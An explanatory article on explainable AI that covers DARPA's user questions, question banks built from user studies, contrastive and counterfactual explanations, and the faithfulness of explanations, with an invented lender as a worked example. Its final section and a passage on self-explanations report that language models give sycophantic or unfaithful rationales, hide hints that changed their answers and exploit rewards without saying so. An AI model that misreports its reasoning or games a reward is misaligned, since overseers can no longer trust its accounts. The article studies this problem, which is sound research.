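# Questions that explanations of AI systems should answer, and how to tell whether a person has understood a system

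## Explanation, understanding and trust: the terms and a worked example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The systems range from a bank's points formula to the large language models behind chatbots. The people include those who use a system, those who oversee it and those whose applications it scores. Besides producing explanations, the field has to decide which questions an explanation should answer and find out whether the person who received it understands the system or only feels better about it.

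### Six questions and six statements

One list of such questions comes from DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA planned its explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). In August 2016 the programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to researchers who might bid for funding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) shows a user asking an AI system six questions and, beside this, the same user who can make six statements when using the kind of system DARPA hoped to fund.

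| What the user asks today | What the user should later be able to say |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred |

In Gunning's later slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, the fourth statement changes slightly to "I know when you'll fail", and Gunning and Aha (2019) keep that wording in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. This is a stronger claim for a user to make. Someone who has watched a system go wrong a few times can say when it fails, but saying when it will fail means predicting what happens in cases that nobody has run yet.

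DARPA's funding call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes particular users the agency had in mind, including an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity for investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous vehicle or aircraft on later missions. Other researchers have since drawn up lists of questions for other people, but the six questions are a good place to start, partly because the two columns of the table do not work quite as they seem to.

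The six statements in the right-hand column are all self-reports, beginning with "I know" or "I understand". A confident user who has misread the system will make them as sincerely as one who has understood it. Gunning's plan for evaluating the programme was more careful than the picture. It put users' ratings of an explanation's clarity and usefulness under "user satisfaction" and, under a separate heading, tasks in which users predict what the system will do and how they should intervene. Gunning and Aha likewise count the ability to predict a system's decisions in new situations as part of understanding it, and treat satisfaction as a separate, subjective rating.

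The last row has a different fault. The user asks how to correct a mistake, but the sixth statement promises only a diagnosis, which does not answer the question. Someone who knows that toast set off the smoke alarm may still not know how to make the alarm ignore toast. DARPA doubted from the start that correction was achievable, which may be why the statement promises less than the user asked for. Gunning's slides list correction among the aims with the qualifier "(perhaps)" and mark it "Extra Credit" in the evaluation plan. In the funding call, DARPA warned that letting users correct mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

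Ten years later, DARPA is still asking these questions, now about systems that do much more. *AI Forge* (2026), a research guide it prepared with two other US government bodies, discusses AI agents, which set goals, make plans, use tools and update a memory as they go. Asking an agent "why did you do that?" means asking about a whole sequence of actions, and the cause of a failure may lie many steps before anything visibly went wrong.

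### An invented lender

A small example makes it easier to keep these things apart. The lender in it is invented, and so are its applicants and all the numbers. It gives every applicant a score:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) − 4 × missed payments + years in current job

It approves anyone who scores 20 or more and refuses everyone else.

An employee applies with an income of 44, one missed payment and one year in the job. Income contributes 22 points, the missed payment takes away 4 and the year in the job adds 1. The total is 19, and the lender refuses.

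Nobody at the lender has noticed that its software records zero years in the current job for every self-employed person, however long they have been working. A self-employed applicant has an income of 38, no missed payments and ten years of work. The score should be 19 + 10 = 29, a comfortable approval. The software enters zero instead of ten, so the score is 19 and the lender refuses this applicant too.

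So the two applicants get the same score and the same letter. By the lender's own rule, one refusal is correct and the other is a mistake, but the output doesn't show which. The formula correctly adds up whatever numbers it receives, so it isn't the source of the mistake. A loan officer could know the formula by heart, check any score by hand and say "I know when you'll fail", yet have no idea that the system wrongly refuses self-employed people every day.

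Suppose the officer finds out about the zeros, so that "I know why you erred" becomes true. The officer still has to correct the error. The proper correction is to record the years of work, which requires knowledge of the form and the database and permission to change them. A quicker fix, adding ten points to the score of everyone who is self-employed, would approve the applicant with ten years of work. But it would also approve someone with an income of 24 and no missed payments who started a business last month, because it would raise that person's score from the 12 points given by the lender's rule to 22.

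### Models, systems and explanations

In this field, a *model* is a procedure that turns an input into an output. In most modern systems, a computer has worked out the procedure from past data, but people can also write one by hand. The lender's formula is a very simple model. The *system* is the model and everything around it, which here means the application form, the software that fills in the years, the cut-off at 20 and the screen that the loan officer reads. People deal with the whole system, and the lender's problem is in a part of it outside the model.

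A *large language model* is a model that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text, one word or part of a word at a time. Nobody writes down the procedure it follows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies lie in the billions of computations behind each word. Anthropic says it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Anyone who has the lender's formula and the inputs can redo the whole calculation by hand, but even the maker of a language model cannot give a comparable account of how it produces its output.

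An *explanation* is an answer to a question that someone has about a system, and its quality depends on the question and the person. "You scored 19 and needed 20" is a fine answer for an employee who wonders how close the decision was, but it is nearly useless to an inspector who wants to know whether the lender treats self-employed people fairly. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA left out most of this variation. It told bidders to assume a user who knows the subject but is not an expert in machine learning, and said that they did not need to tailor explanations to a user's expertise. This simplifies an experiment but does not give an applicant and an inspector the different answers they need.

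A *local explanation* concerns one output. For the employee it is the sum 22 − 4 + 1 = 19. A *global explanation* concerns how the system works in general, and for the lender most people would give the formula and the cut-off. A local explanation can reveal something that the global one does not. The lender's formula gives no sign of the defect, but the local explanation for the self-employed applicant, 19 points for income and 0 for years in the job, shows it to a reader who knows about the ten years. The applicant would notice it at once, while a loan officer who had only the file would probably miss it.

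### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be untrue, whether or not people believe it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If the lender tells the employee that the loan was too big for the salary, the employee may well believe it. But the formula doesn't include the loan amount, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

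People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve. They have learned something useful about when the system is right, but nothing about how it works. Gunning's later slides show an image classifier that labels a picture as a cat and gives fur, whiskers and claws as its reasons. Those are good reasons for a person to call something a cat, but only experiments on the network could settle whether it used them.

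The distinction matters most for language models, which will explain themselves fluently to anyone who asks. A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such accounts are unlikely to come from real introspection, that asking for an explanation may change the answer, and that a model may offer a coherent but misleading rationale because it tends to go along with the user. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) raises a similar doubt about models' reports of their own state, such as "I'm uncertain". When the researchers changed how they framed the situation, the reports shifted even though the state stayed the same.

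Some evidence does support the faithfulness of self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had other AI models predict what a language model would do, with and without its self-explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations that were pure invention would be unlikely to help this much. But the same paper also describes a model that explained its choice in a dilemma about whether to swerve, then swerved, contrary to its own explanation, when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians. These results are easier to reconcile if faithfulness is treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued it should be. Self-explanations can be informative on average and still badly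 mislead in a particular case, and a reader who has only the explanation cannot tell when that has happened.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works and what it will do. It is unrelated to a machine learning model. The loan officer's mental model might include the belief that a long working history helps an applicant, which is true for employees but not for the self-employed. Everyone who deals with a system already has a mental model of it before getting an explanation, so whoever explains the system has to take that model into account. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in DARPA's programme name users' mistaken ideas about how AI works as an obstacle they had not foreseen. Philosophers disagree about what a person needs, besides an accurate mental model, to count as understanding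 a system.

*Trust* is the attitude of expecting a system to do well, and *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that either can occur without the other. A loan officer may not trust the score but follow it anyway because the employer insists. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that people may trust an AI system more after seeing an explanation even if they still do not understand how the system works.

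An overseer should aim for *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring appropriate reliance from how often people agree with a system. Suppose that the lender's score gives the right decision for 95 applicants in every 100. An officer who always follows the score will be right 95 times but will catch none of the five mistakes. To rely on the score appropriately, the officer would have to uphold the employee's 19 and overturn the self-employed applicant's 19, and trusting the score more or less overall will not help the officer tell those two cases apart.

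## Lists of questions that users ask about AI systems

The questions on a list depend a good deal on who supplied them. DARPA's planners wrote their six questions for imagined users. Other lists come from programmers, internet users, designers, and people with the system in front of them.

### From MYCIN to Zednik

The oldest list has only two questions, WHY and HOW. Doctors could type them into MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN worked through several hundred if-then rules and asked the doctor for facts as it needed them. If the doctor replied WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and a second WHY displayed the goal that the rule served. WHY therefore meant roughly "why do you want to know?", which is not what most people now mean when they ask an AI system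 why. HOW displayed the rules that had produced a conclusion.

Both commands were easy to provide because the program already stored the answers as rules. They could not provide any information that was missing from the rules. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, gave a well-known example in 1983. One rule kept the program from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The program could show a doctor this rule but not the medical reason for it, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth.

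In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what users want to know about context-aware applications, which act on sensor data about a person's situation (for example, a phone that mutes itself in meetings). They described such applications to people online and collected the questions these people wanted to ask. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) lists the resulting types: input, output, why, why not, how, what if, what else, certainty and control. Certainty and control differ somewhat from the rest, because someone who asks how likely the phone is to be right, or how to stop it muting itself, is deciding what to do with it and may have no interest in how it works.

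*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists ten questions drawn from the research literature. It calls them triggers because each can prompt a user to look for an explanation. Four resemble Lim and Dey's types: how the system works, what it just did, why it didn't do something else, and what it would have done if some detail had been different. The other six are more practical. Users want to know how to use the system, what it achieves, what it will do next, how much effort it will take, how to avoid its failure modes, and what to do when it gets something wrong.

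Hoffman and colleagues paired every trigger with a goal. Someone who asks about failure modes wants to limit errors, and someone who asks what the system will do next wants to be able to trust it because it is predictable. The pairing helps a designer tell when an answer has achieved its goal. But the goal paired with "How does it work?" is a "feeling of satisfaction at having achieved an understanding", and a bad explanation can produce that feeling as well as a good one can.

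In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik sorted questions by who asks them. He adapted a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who had separated the job a brain or computer does, the procedure it follows, and the machinery that carries out the procedure. People who operate a system mostly need to know *what* it does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. People whose cases it decides ask *why*, meaning what about them or the world makes the output appropriate. Developers ask *how* the procedure runs and *where* in the system each step happens, because they have to change it. At the invented lender, asking where would lead a programmer to the code that writes a zero for every self-employed applicant. Zednik reasoned from people's roles and did not interview anyone, so his scheme describes what each group ought to need, and a real loan officer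 may well ask a developer's question.

### How Liao, Gruen and Miller made their question bank

The best-known list is the XAI Question Bank, which Liao and colleagues made at IBM. They wanted to find the gaps between what explanation research offered and what designers of AI products needed.

The researchers used surveys of the field to list the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce, ignoring technical differences that a user would never see, and then matched each kind to a question it could answer. They took four question types from Lim and Dey: *how*, *why*, *why not* and *what if*. They added two more based on the techniques. *How to be that* asks what would have to change for a case to get a different result, and *how to still be this* asks how much could change without altering the result. These two and *what if* are *counterfactual* questions, meaning they ask what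 the system would do if the input were different. The researchers also added three types for plain facts about a model: its input (the data it learned from), its output and its performance. Each of the nine resulting categories had a leading question and two or three further examples. Four other experts in the field checked the matching of techniques to questions.

The table below follows that matching, with decision trees and rules in one row. Its last column applies each technique to the invented lender, especially to the employee who fell one point short (income 44, one missed payment, one year in the job). A *feature* is one piece of information about a case, such as income.

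| Subject of the explanation | What the technique produces | Questions it can answer | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | The weight of each feature | How | A missed payment costs as many points as 8,000 euros of income adds |
| The whole model | A decision tree or set of rules that approximates the model | How, why, why not, what if | An income of 40 or more with no missed payments means approval |
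| One output | The contribution of each feature | Why | Income +22, missed payment −4, year in the job +1 |
| One output | The rule or branch that the case falls under | Why, how to still be this | Nobody with an income of 44 or less, a missed payment and at most one year in the job reaches 20 |
| A changed input | How the result moves as one feature changes | What if, how to be that, how to still be this | The refusal stands until income reaches 46 |
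| A changed input | The features that would flip the result | Why, why not, how to be that | Without the missed payment the score would be 23 |
| Examples | A similar case with the same result | Why, how to still be this | Someone with an income of 43, one missed payment and two years in the job scored 19.5 and also got a refusal |
| Examples | A similar case with a different result | Why, why not, how to be that | Someone with the same income and missed payment but two years in the job scored 20 and got the loan |

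Some of these matches hold only part of the time. Liao and colleagues warn that a tree that approximates a complicated model will not fit every case, so it may correctly answer "why?" for most users but not for the one asking. Estimates of how much each feature contributed can have the same weakness. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) describes how a popular technique, LIME, produces them. It makes slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. The lender doesn't need LIME, because its formula is already linear. For a large neural network, the result is an approximation around one case, and Liao and Varshney note that such approximations can miss corner cases or even be unfaithful to what the model computed.

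No technique in the table answers the questions about input, output and performance. Somebody has to find out those facts and write them down.

With the nine categories laid out on virtual cards, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Most of them chose a product they knew well and listed the questions its users ask before going through the cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers discarded 22 that did not apply to AI products in general, such as a request for the summary of an article. They grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question:

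- how the system will change over time
- how users can change it
- why it uses a particular feature or kind of data
- what a technical term means
- how other people have fared with it

The original categories covered 73% of the questions, or 84% excluding the discarded ones. These figures probably overstate the bank's coverage slightly, because a question counted as covered if it fit under one of the nine headings, even when no card had a similar question. The 170 questions also came from the whole of each interview, so the cards may have prompted some of them.

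Many of the designers ranked "why" and "why not" questions as the most important. These questions came up for every product, usually after the system had done something surprising. One designer, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said that the reason for a predicted delay determines what the user does next. The user can't do anything about the weather but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. Another complained that she could use LIME to learn that a garment wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would do better.

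Performance ranked near the bottom. The designers hesitated to show users accuracy figures, which lay people find hard to interpret and which may not match their experience of the system. They thought users wanted to know whether the performance was good enough for the job at hand. The counterfactual categories also ranked low, with only three of the 170 questions. But few commercial products answered such questions at the time, and Liao and colleagues suggest that people may start asking them once they know they can.

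### Trying the bank on users

Like MYCIN's two commands, the question bank started from what the technology could already answer. Its user questions came from interviews with designers about users. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim a complete analysis of users' needs and that all their interviewees worked for one company.

The bank was soon among the most cited works in the field, but Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found only a few studies that had tried it out on users. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, they report their own study of 12 art historians, who each spent about 25 minutes using an image search system called imgs.ai for their current research while thinking aloud. The researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then matched what the art historians had said to the bank's 49 questions and marked whatever did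 not fit.

They ended up with 11 new questions. Four are about the output: where an image in the results comes from, what range of material the system can return, how much of it there is, and why the system shows certain images before the user has done anything. Two are about the effect of settings that users can change. Two are about how updates have affected the system and whether it learns from the individual user. One is about who made the system and who is responsible for it. The last two, about what the system can do and what a given button does, went into a new category for the user interface.

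It is debatable whether that last category belongs in the bank, since a question about a button seems to belong in a manual. Liao and colleagues knew of published usability guidelines that touched on explanation, but saw little in them that a designer could act on. Sipos and colleagues reply that designers should recognise a need whether or not they can meet it. That seems right for a list of what users ask, though it makes the list harder to turn into a product. Sipos and colleagues also found faults in the existing questions. They often could not tell whether a remark belonged under "How does the system make predictions?" or "What is the system's overall logic?", and they thought terms such as "instance" and "data" were too vague.

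Sipos and colleagues studied only twelve art historians using one tool, but they see their results as agreeing with another study from 2023, in which Kim and colleagues surveyed 20 users of an app that identifies birds. All kinds of users of that app wanted information that would help them use it better, while those interested in the details of the AI were mostly technical professionals.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied people who had little or no experience of AI and might be affected by it. Their 24 participants in Austria included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm, never put into use, that Austria's public employment service had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Each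 participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question a researcher about it for half an hour. They asked their own questions for the first 15 minutes, and then the researcher gave them a shortened version of the question bank.

This arrangement separates what novices ask unprompted from what they ask with a question bank in front of them. They asked most of their questions about training data, and all of their questions about how reliable the predictions were, only after seeing the bank. Questions about errors and limitations came up without it, as did most questions about which features the employment algorithm used. Novices also asked 14 questions about the bank's own vocabulary. For example, one job-seeker did not understand "trained" in a question about the data a system was trained on.

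The *XAI Novice Question Bank* that Schmude and colleagues compiled from these sessions has 26 questions, 11 of which were already in the original. The new questions are mostly about the context in which the model is used. Participants asked why the system was being deployed, who was responsible for it, what would happen afterwards, and whether deploying it was right at all. They also asked how it would affect the relationship between counsellor and job-seeker, how it would fit into the organisation, what it would cost, and how it would handle a particular case, sometimes their own. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it operated.

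The questions also varied with the system. Of the 31 questions about features, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, whereas 30 of the 31 about everyday operation concerned the wristband, such as whether you can shower with it. Even a well-made list from one application may therefore be a poor guide to another. Several participants also said that they were missing something important but couldn't say what it was. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps blind spots, and a collection of users' questions can't include them because users couldn't put them into questions.

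### Robots, chatbots and agents

The largest recent collection concerns household robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos of robots cooking, cleaning and folding clothes, along with written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They asked each person which questions the robot should be able to answer and how important each answer was, from 1 to 5. They sorted the resulting 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

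Questions about the details of what the robot had done were the most common, at 21.4%, followed by questions about what else it could do, at 12.6%. Why-questions made up 9.8%. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something or how it catches its own mistakes, made up only 6.1%, but people rated them the most important, averaging 4.01. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions scored lower.

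IBM's designers had put "why" questions near the top, so the two studies seem to disagree. This may be partly because the designers said that users ask why after a surprise, and the videos mostly showed robots succeeding. The gap is also modest, since every category scored above 3.5. What people had already seen affected their questions. Details of execution accounted for 36% of questions after the written reports, which gave only an outline, and 16% after the videos. The 76 people who knew little about robots asked more about simple facts, while the 24 with more experience asked more about what might go wrong.

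A robot with a language model attached can answer any of these questions fluently, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that the model may make up the answer if the robot has not logged what it did. They see the list partly as a specification of what a robot needs to record.

Studies of chatbots that explain other AI systems show that users' questions depend heavily on the help they get in asking them. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), lay users often struggled to formulate questions, so the researchers had their tool suggest some. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people judged loan applications with the help of an assistant based on a language model and sent it 1,946 messages. Around 40% of these drew on five questions that the researchers had supplied as hints, which makes the log weak evidence of what people want to know. Some users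 also asked the assistant whether it considered the applicant creditworthy. Similarly, one of Schmude and colleagues' participants asked the researcher how he would vote. These people were looking for someone else's judgement and may not have wanted an explanation.

In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), non-experts asked 358 questions while discussing AI explanations. Of these, 87 were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is. The rest were about the explanation they were discussing, including how the method behind it worked, or about other predictions and other methods.

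The original bank applies fairly well to language models that produce a single piece of output. *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022) describes workshops on models that write computer code. The researchers sorted many of the questions into the bank's existing categories and added two new ones, one for system requirements and impact and one for limitations.

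Agents fit it less well, because they take many steps and the user may want to know about any of them. *From Features to Actions* (2026) gives examples of questions about a whole run: why an agent chose a tool, why it abandoned a strategy, and why it failed to recover after an error. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) distinguishes four questions an auditor might ask about a single action: which policy it rested on, where the values in it came from (the account number in a payment, for example), how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Answering each question may require a different part of the record.

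When several agents work together, *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) adds the question of which agent performed which step, and points out that uncertainty can build up from one step to the next. Showing users everything does not solve the problem, since the paper reports that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than people can review. Developers interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) wanted to know what information their agents had fetched and why, and how the agents had interacted. All of these questions about agents come from researchers and developers. People who let an agent handle their email or shopping may ask quite different ones, as the art historians and job-seekers did.

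### The lists side by side

Nearly every list has some version of "why this output?" and "how does it work?". The table compares them on three other matters.

| List | Where the questions came from | When it fails | How to put it right | Purpose and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's commands | Its programmers | No | No | No |
| Lim and Dey | People online, given scenarios | Certainty | Control | No |
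| Hoffman and colleagues | Research literature | Avoiding failure modes | What to do when it is wrong | What it achieves |
| Zednik | Philosophical analysis of roles | No | Where each step happens | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Existing techniques, then 20 designers | Performance | How users can change it | No |
| Sipos and colleagues (additions to the bank) | 12 art historians at work | How updates have changed it | No | Who made it and who is responsible |
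| Schmude and colleagues | 24 novices voting on adoption | Errors, limitations, reliability | Within questions about the organisation | Seven questions |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | 100 people shown household robots | Potential problems | Mainly how the robot corrects itself | Who can give it orders |
| *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* | Researchers | How a failure spread | No | No |

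Most of the lists include "why this output?" The main exception is the novices' list, because the novices were voting on systems that had not yet given them an output. Most lists also include a question about failure, but fewer include one about correcting it. Only Hoffman and colleagues' list has a question close to DARPA's "How do I correct an error?", and a question about changing the system was added to the question bank only after designers reported it from users. Questions about who is responsible appear only where researchers consulted users or people whom a system might affect. These questions would be hard to derive from a survey of techniques, since no technique answers them.

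None of the nine lists includes the question of whether an explanation is faithful. The closest question is in *Conversational Explanations*, where people asked how the method had produced the explanation they were reading.

The lender's mistake about self-employed applicants is a fair test of the question bank. The questions in the input category don't help, because they are about the training data, and the lender's zeros come in with each new application. Asking "Why?" does reveal the zero, but only someone who knows the applicant's history would find it odd.

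## Answering why the system did one thing and not another

Suppose the employee who scored 19 asks the loan officer, "Why did you refuse me?" The officer knows the formula and has the file, but still can't tell how to answer, because the employee hasn't said why they expected a different decision. If a colleague on the same salary got a loan last week, the employee needs a different answer than if the lender approved their own application a year ago.

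### Fact and foil

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is incomplete until we know which alternatives the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate an apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. In 1990 he proposed the difference condition, which requires a good answer to cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

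Suppose the colleague also earns 44 and has one missed payment, but has been in the job for two years. The colleague scored 20 and got the loan. The employee's missed payment helped to cause the refusal, but it fails Lipton's test because the colleague has one too. The right answer is the employee's shorter time in the job. The answer changes if the comparison is with the employee's application last year, when the employee earned the same, had no missed payments and had only just started work. That application scored 22, and the right answer is now the missed payment. The employee has also been in the job a year longer since then, but that added a point, so it can't be a cause of the refusal.

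Miller's (2018) review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to AI researchers, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their features. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to answer that the insect has six legs. A fly also has six legs, so "why not a fly?" needs a different answer, such as the number of eyes. Neither answer has to list all the features of a beetle. Lipton had argued that asking "why this, rather than not this?" amounts to asking for all the causes. A system that responds to "why?" with every feature's weight is more or less answering that question.

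People who ask why something happened usually leave the foil (the alternative they have in mind) unstated and rely on the listener to work it out from tone and circumstances. Software can ask the user for the foil, or guess that the user expected whatever normally happens in such cases. A wrong guess can produce a true but useless answer. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

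Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber object to the claim that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. An inspector reconstructing a decision may well want this too. Van Bouwel and Weber agree that people who ask because something surprised them, like the employee, usually have a foil in mind.

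### Causes and justifications

"Why did you refuse me?" can also be a demand for a justification. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) separates why a behaviour occurred from why it is correct. The lender could try to justify refusing the employee by showing that people who miss payments often default. The zero that the software recorded clearly caused the refusal of the self-employed applicant, but the lender could not justify that refusal, even by its own rule.

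People can easily give one kind of answer in place of the other. For example, a loan officer who looks at the self-employed applicant's score might say that the income was too low for someone with no record of steady work. This answer would only hide the mistake, even though it sounds like a reason to refuse a loan.

Even someone who wants to know only the causes of an event has to say which part of it they want explained. Jacovi and colleagues describe a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car drove too fast, and then a hidden bump threw it off the road. If we ask why the car drove at 50 instead of 20, the answer is the debris. If we ask why it left the road when other speeding cars didn't, the answer is probably the bump, but an engineer who heard only that answer wouldn't know to clean the camera.

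### The nearest counterfactual

One way to answer "why was I refused and not approved?" is to describe a slightly different application that the lender would have approved. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give such answers a standard form: the system returned this result because certain variables had these values, and if they had had those other values, with everything else unchanged, it would have returned that result. Ideally the change should be as small as possible. In symbols, the task is to find the input x′ that does the following:

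minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the actual input, f is the system, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between two inputs. For a computer search, Wachter and colleagues turn this into a single expression:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a candidate for missing the desired output, and the second penalises it for differing from the original. The search raises the weight λ in steps until the candidate's output is close enough to the desired one. The person who receives the result doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

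Most of the difficulty lies in d. Is a rise of 2,000 euros a bigger change than another year in a job? Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To find it, take the middle value of the feature among all applicants, measure how far each applicant is from it, and take the middle one of those distances. Suppose the MADs at the lender are 6 for income, 2 for years in the job and 1 for missed payments. The employee then has these ways to reach 20 by changing one thing:

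| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 46 instead of 44 | 20 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| Two years in the job instead of one | 20 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| No missed payment | 23 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

So the nearest counterfactual is an income of 46. But if the other applicants' careers had varied more, with a MAD of 5 years, the extra year would have been the nearest, at a distance of only 0.2. The explanation the employee gets from the formula therefore depends partly on who else applied.

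The search can also return nonsense. Removing a quarter of the missed payment would add one point at a distance of 0.25, which would rank ahead of every change in the table, so someone has to restrict missed payments to whole numbers. If most applicants have never missed a payment, that feature's MAD is zero and the division fails. Images are harder still. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same kind of search, applied to image classifiers, finds changes that flip the label but that people can barely see. The resulting images are not pictures anyone would ever take.

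### Four questions about one refusal

Three of the question bank's questions have simple answers here. *Why?* The missed payment took 4 points off the score. *How to be that?* The employee would need to earn 46 or stay in the job one more year. *How to still be this?* The employee would still be refused when earning anything less than 46. But *what if* the employee moves to a new job that pays 46? The years in the job go back to zero, so the score is 23 − 4 + 0 = 19, and the lender refuses again.

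"An income of 46" is correct only if everything else stays the same, but people often get a rise by changing employer, and the employee would then need 48. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested calculating a change in income together with a change in career, so that the result describes something that could really happen.

The answer the officer should give depends on what the person wants to do. Someone who just wants the loan might like to know that waiting a year will be enough. Hearing about the missed payment wouldn't help them, because they can't go back and pay on time. But if the employee did pay on time and the bank recorded it wrongly, the missed payment is the only thing worth mentioning. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals and choosing them based partly on what the person can change. The officer can't use their formula to make that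 choice, because it doesn't include what the person wants to do.

An inspector looking for discrimination needs to know whether a system's predictions depend on a trait such as race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result, and race may still have mattered in others.

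The self-employed applicant's case shows that a counterfactual can be true of the model but not of the system as a whole. Under the formula, one year in the job would raise the score from 19 to 20. But if the applicant waits a year and reapplies, the software will again record zero time in the job.

### When the system gives its reasons in words

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons include the real cause of an answer by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the hint appears in the model's explanation.

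Anthropic ran a well-known experiment of this kind in 2025, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues). Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and this text is called a *chain of thought*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic found that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

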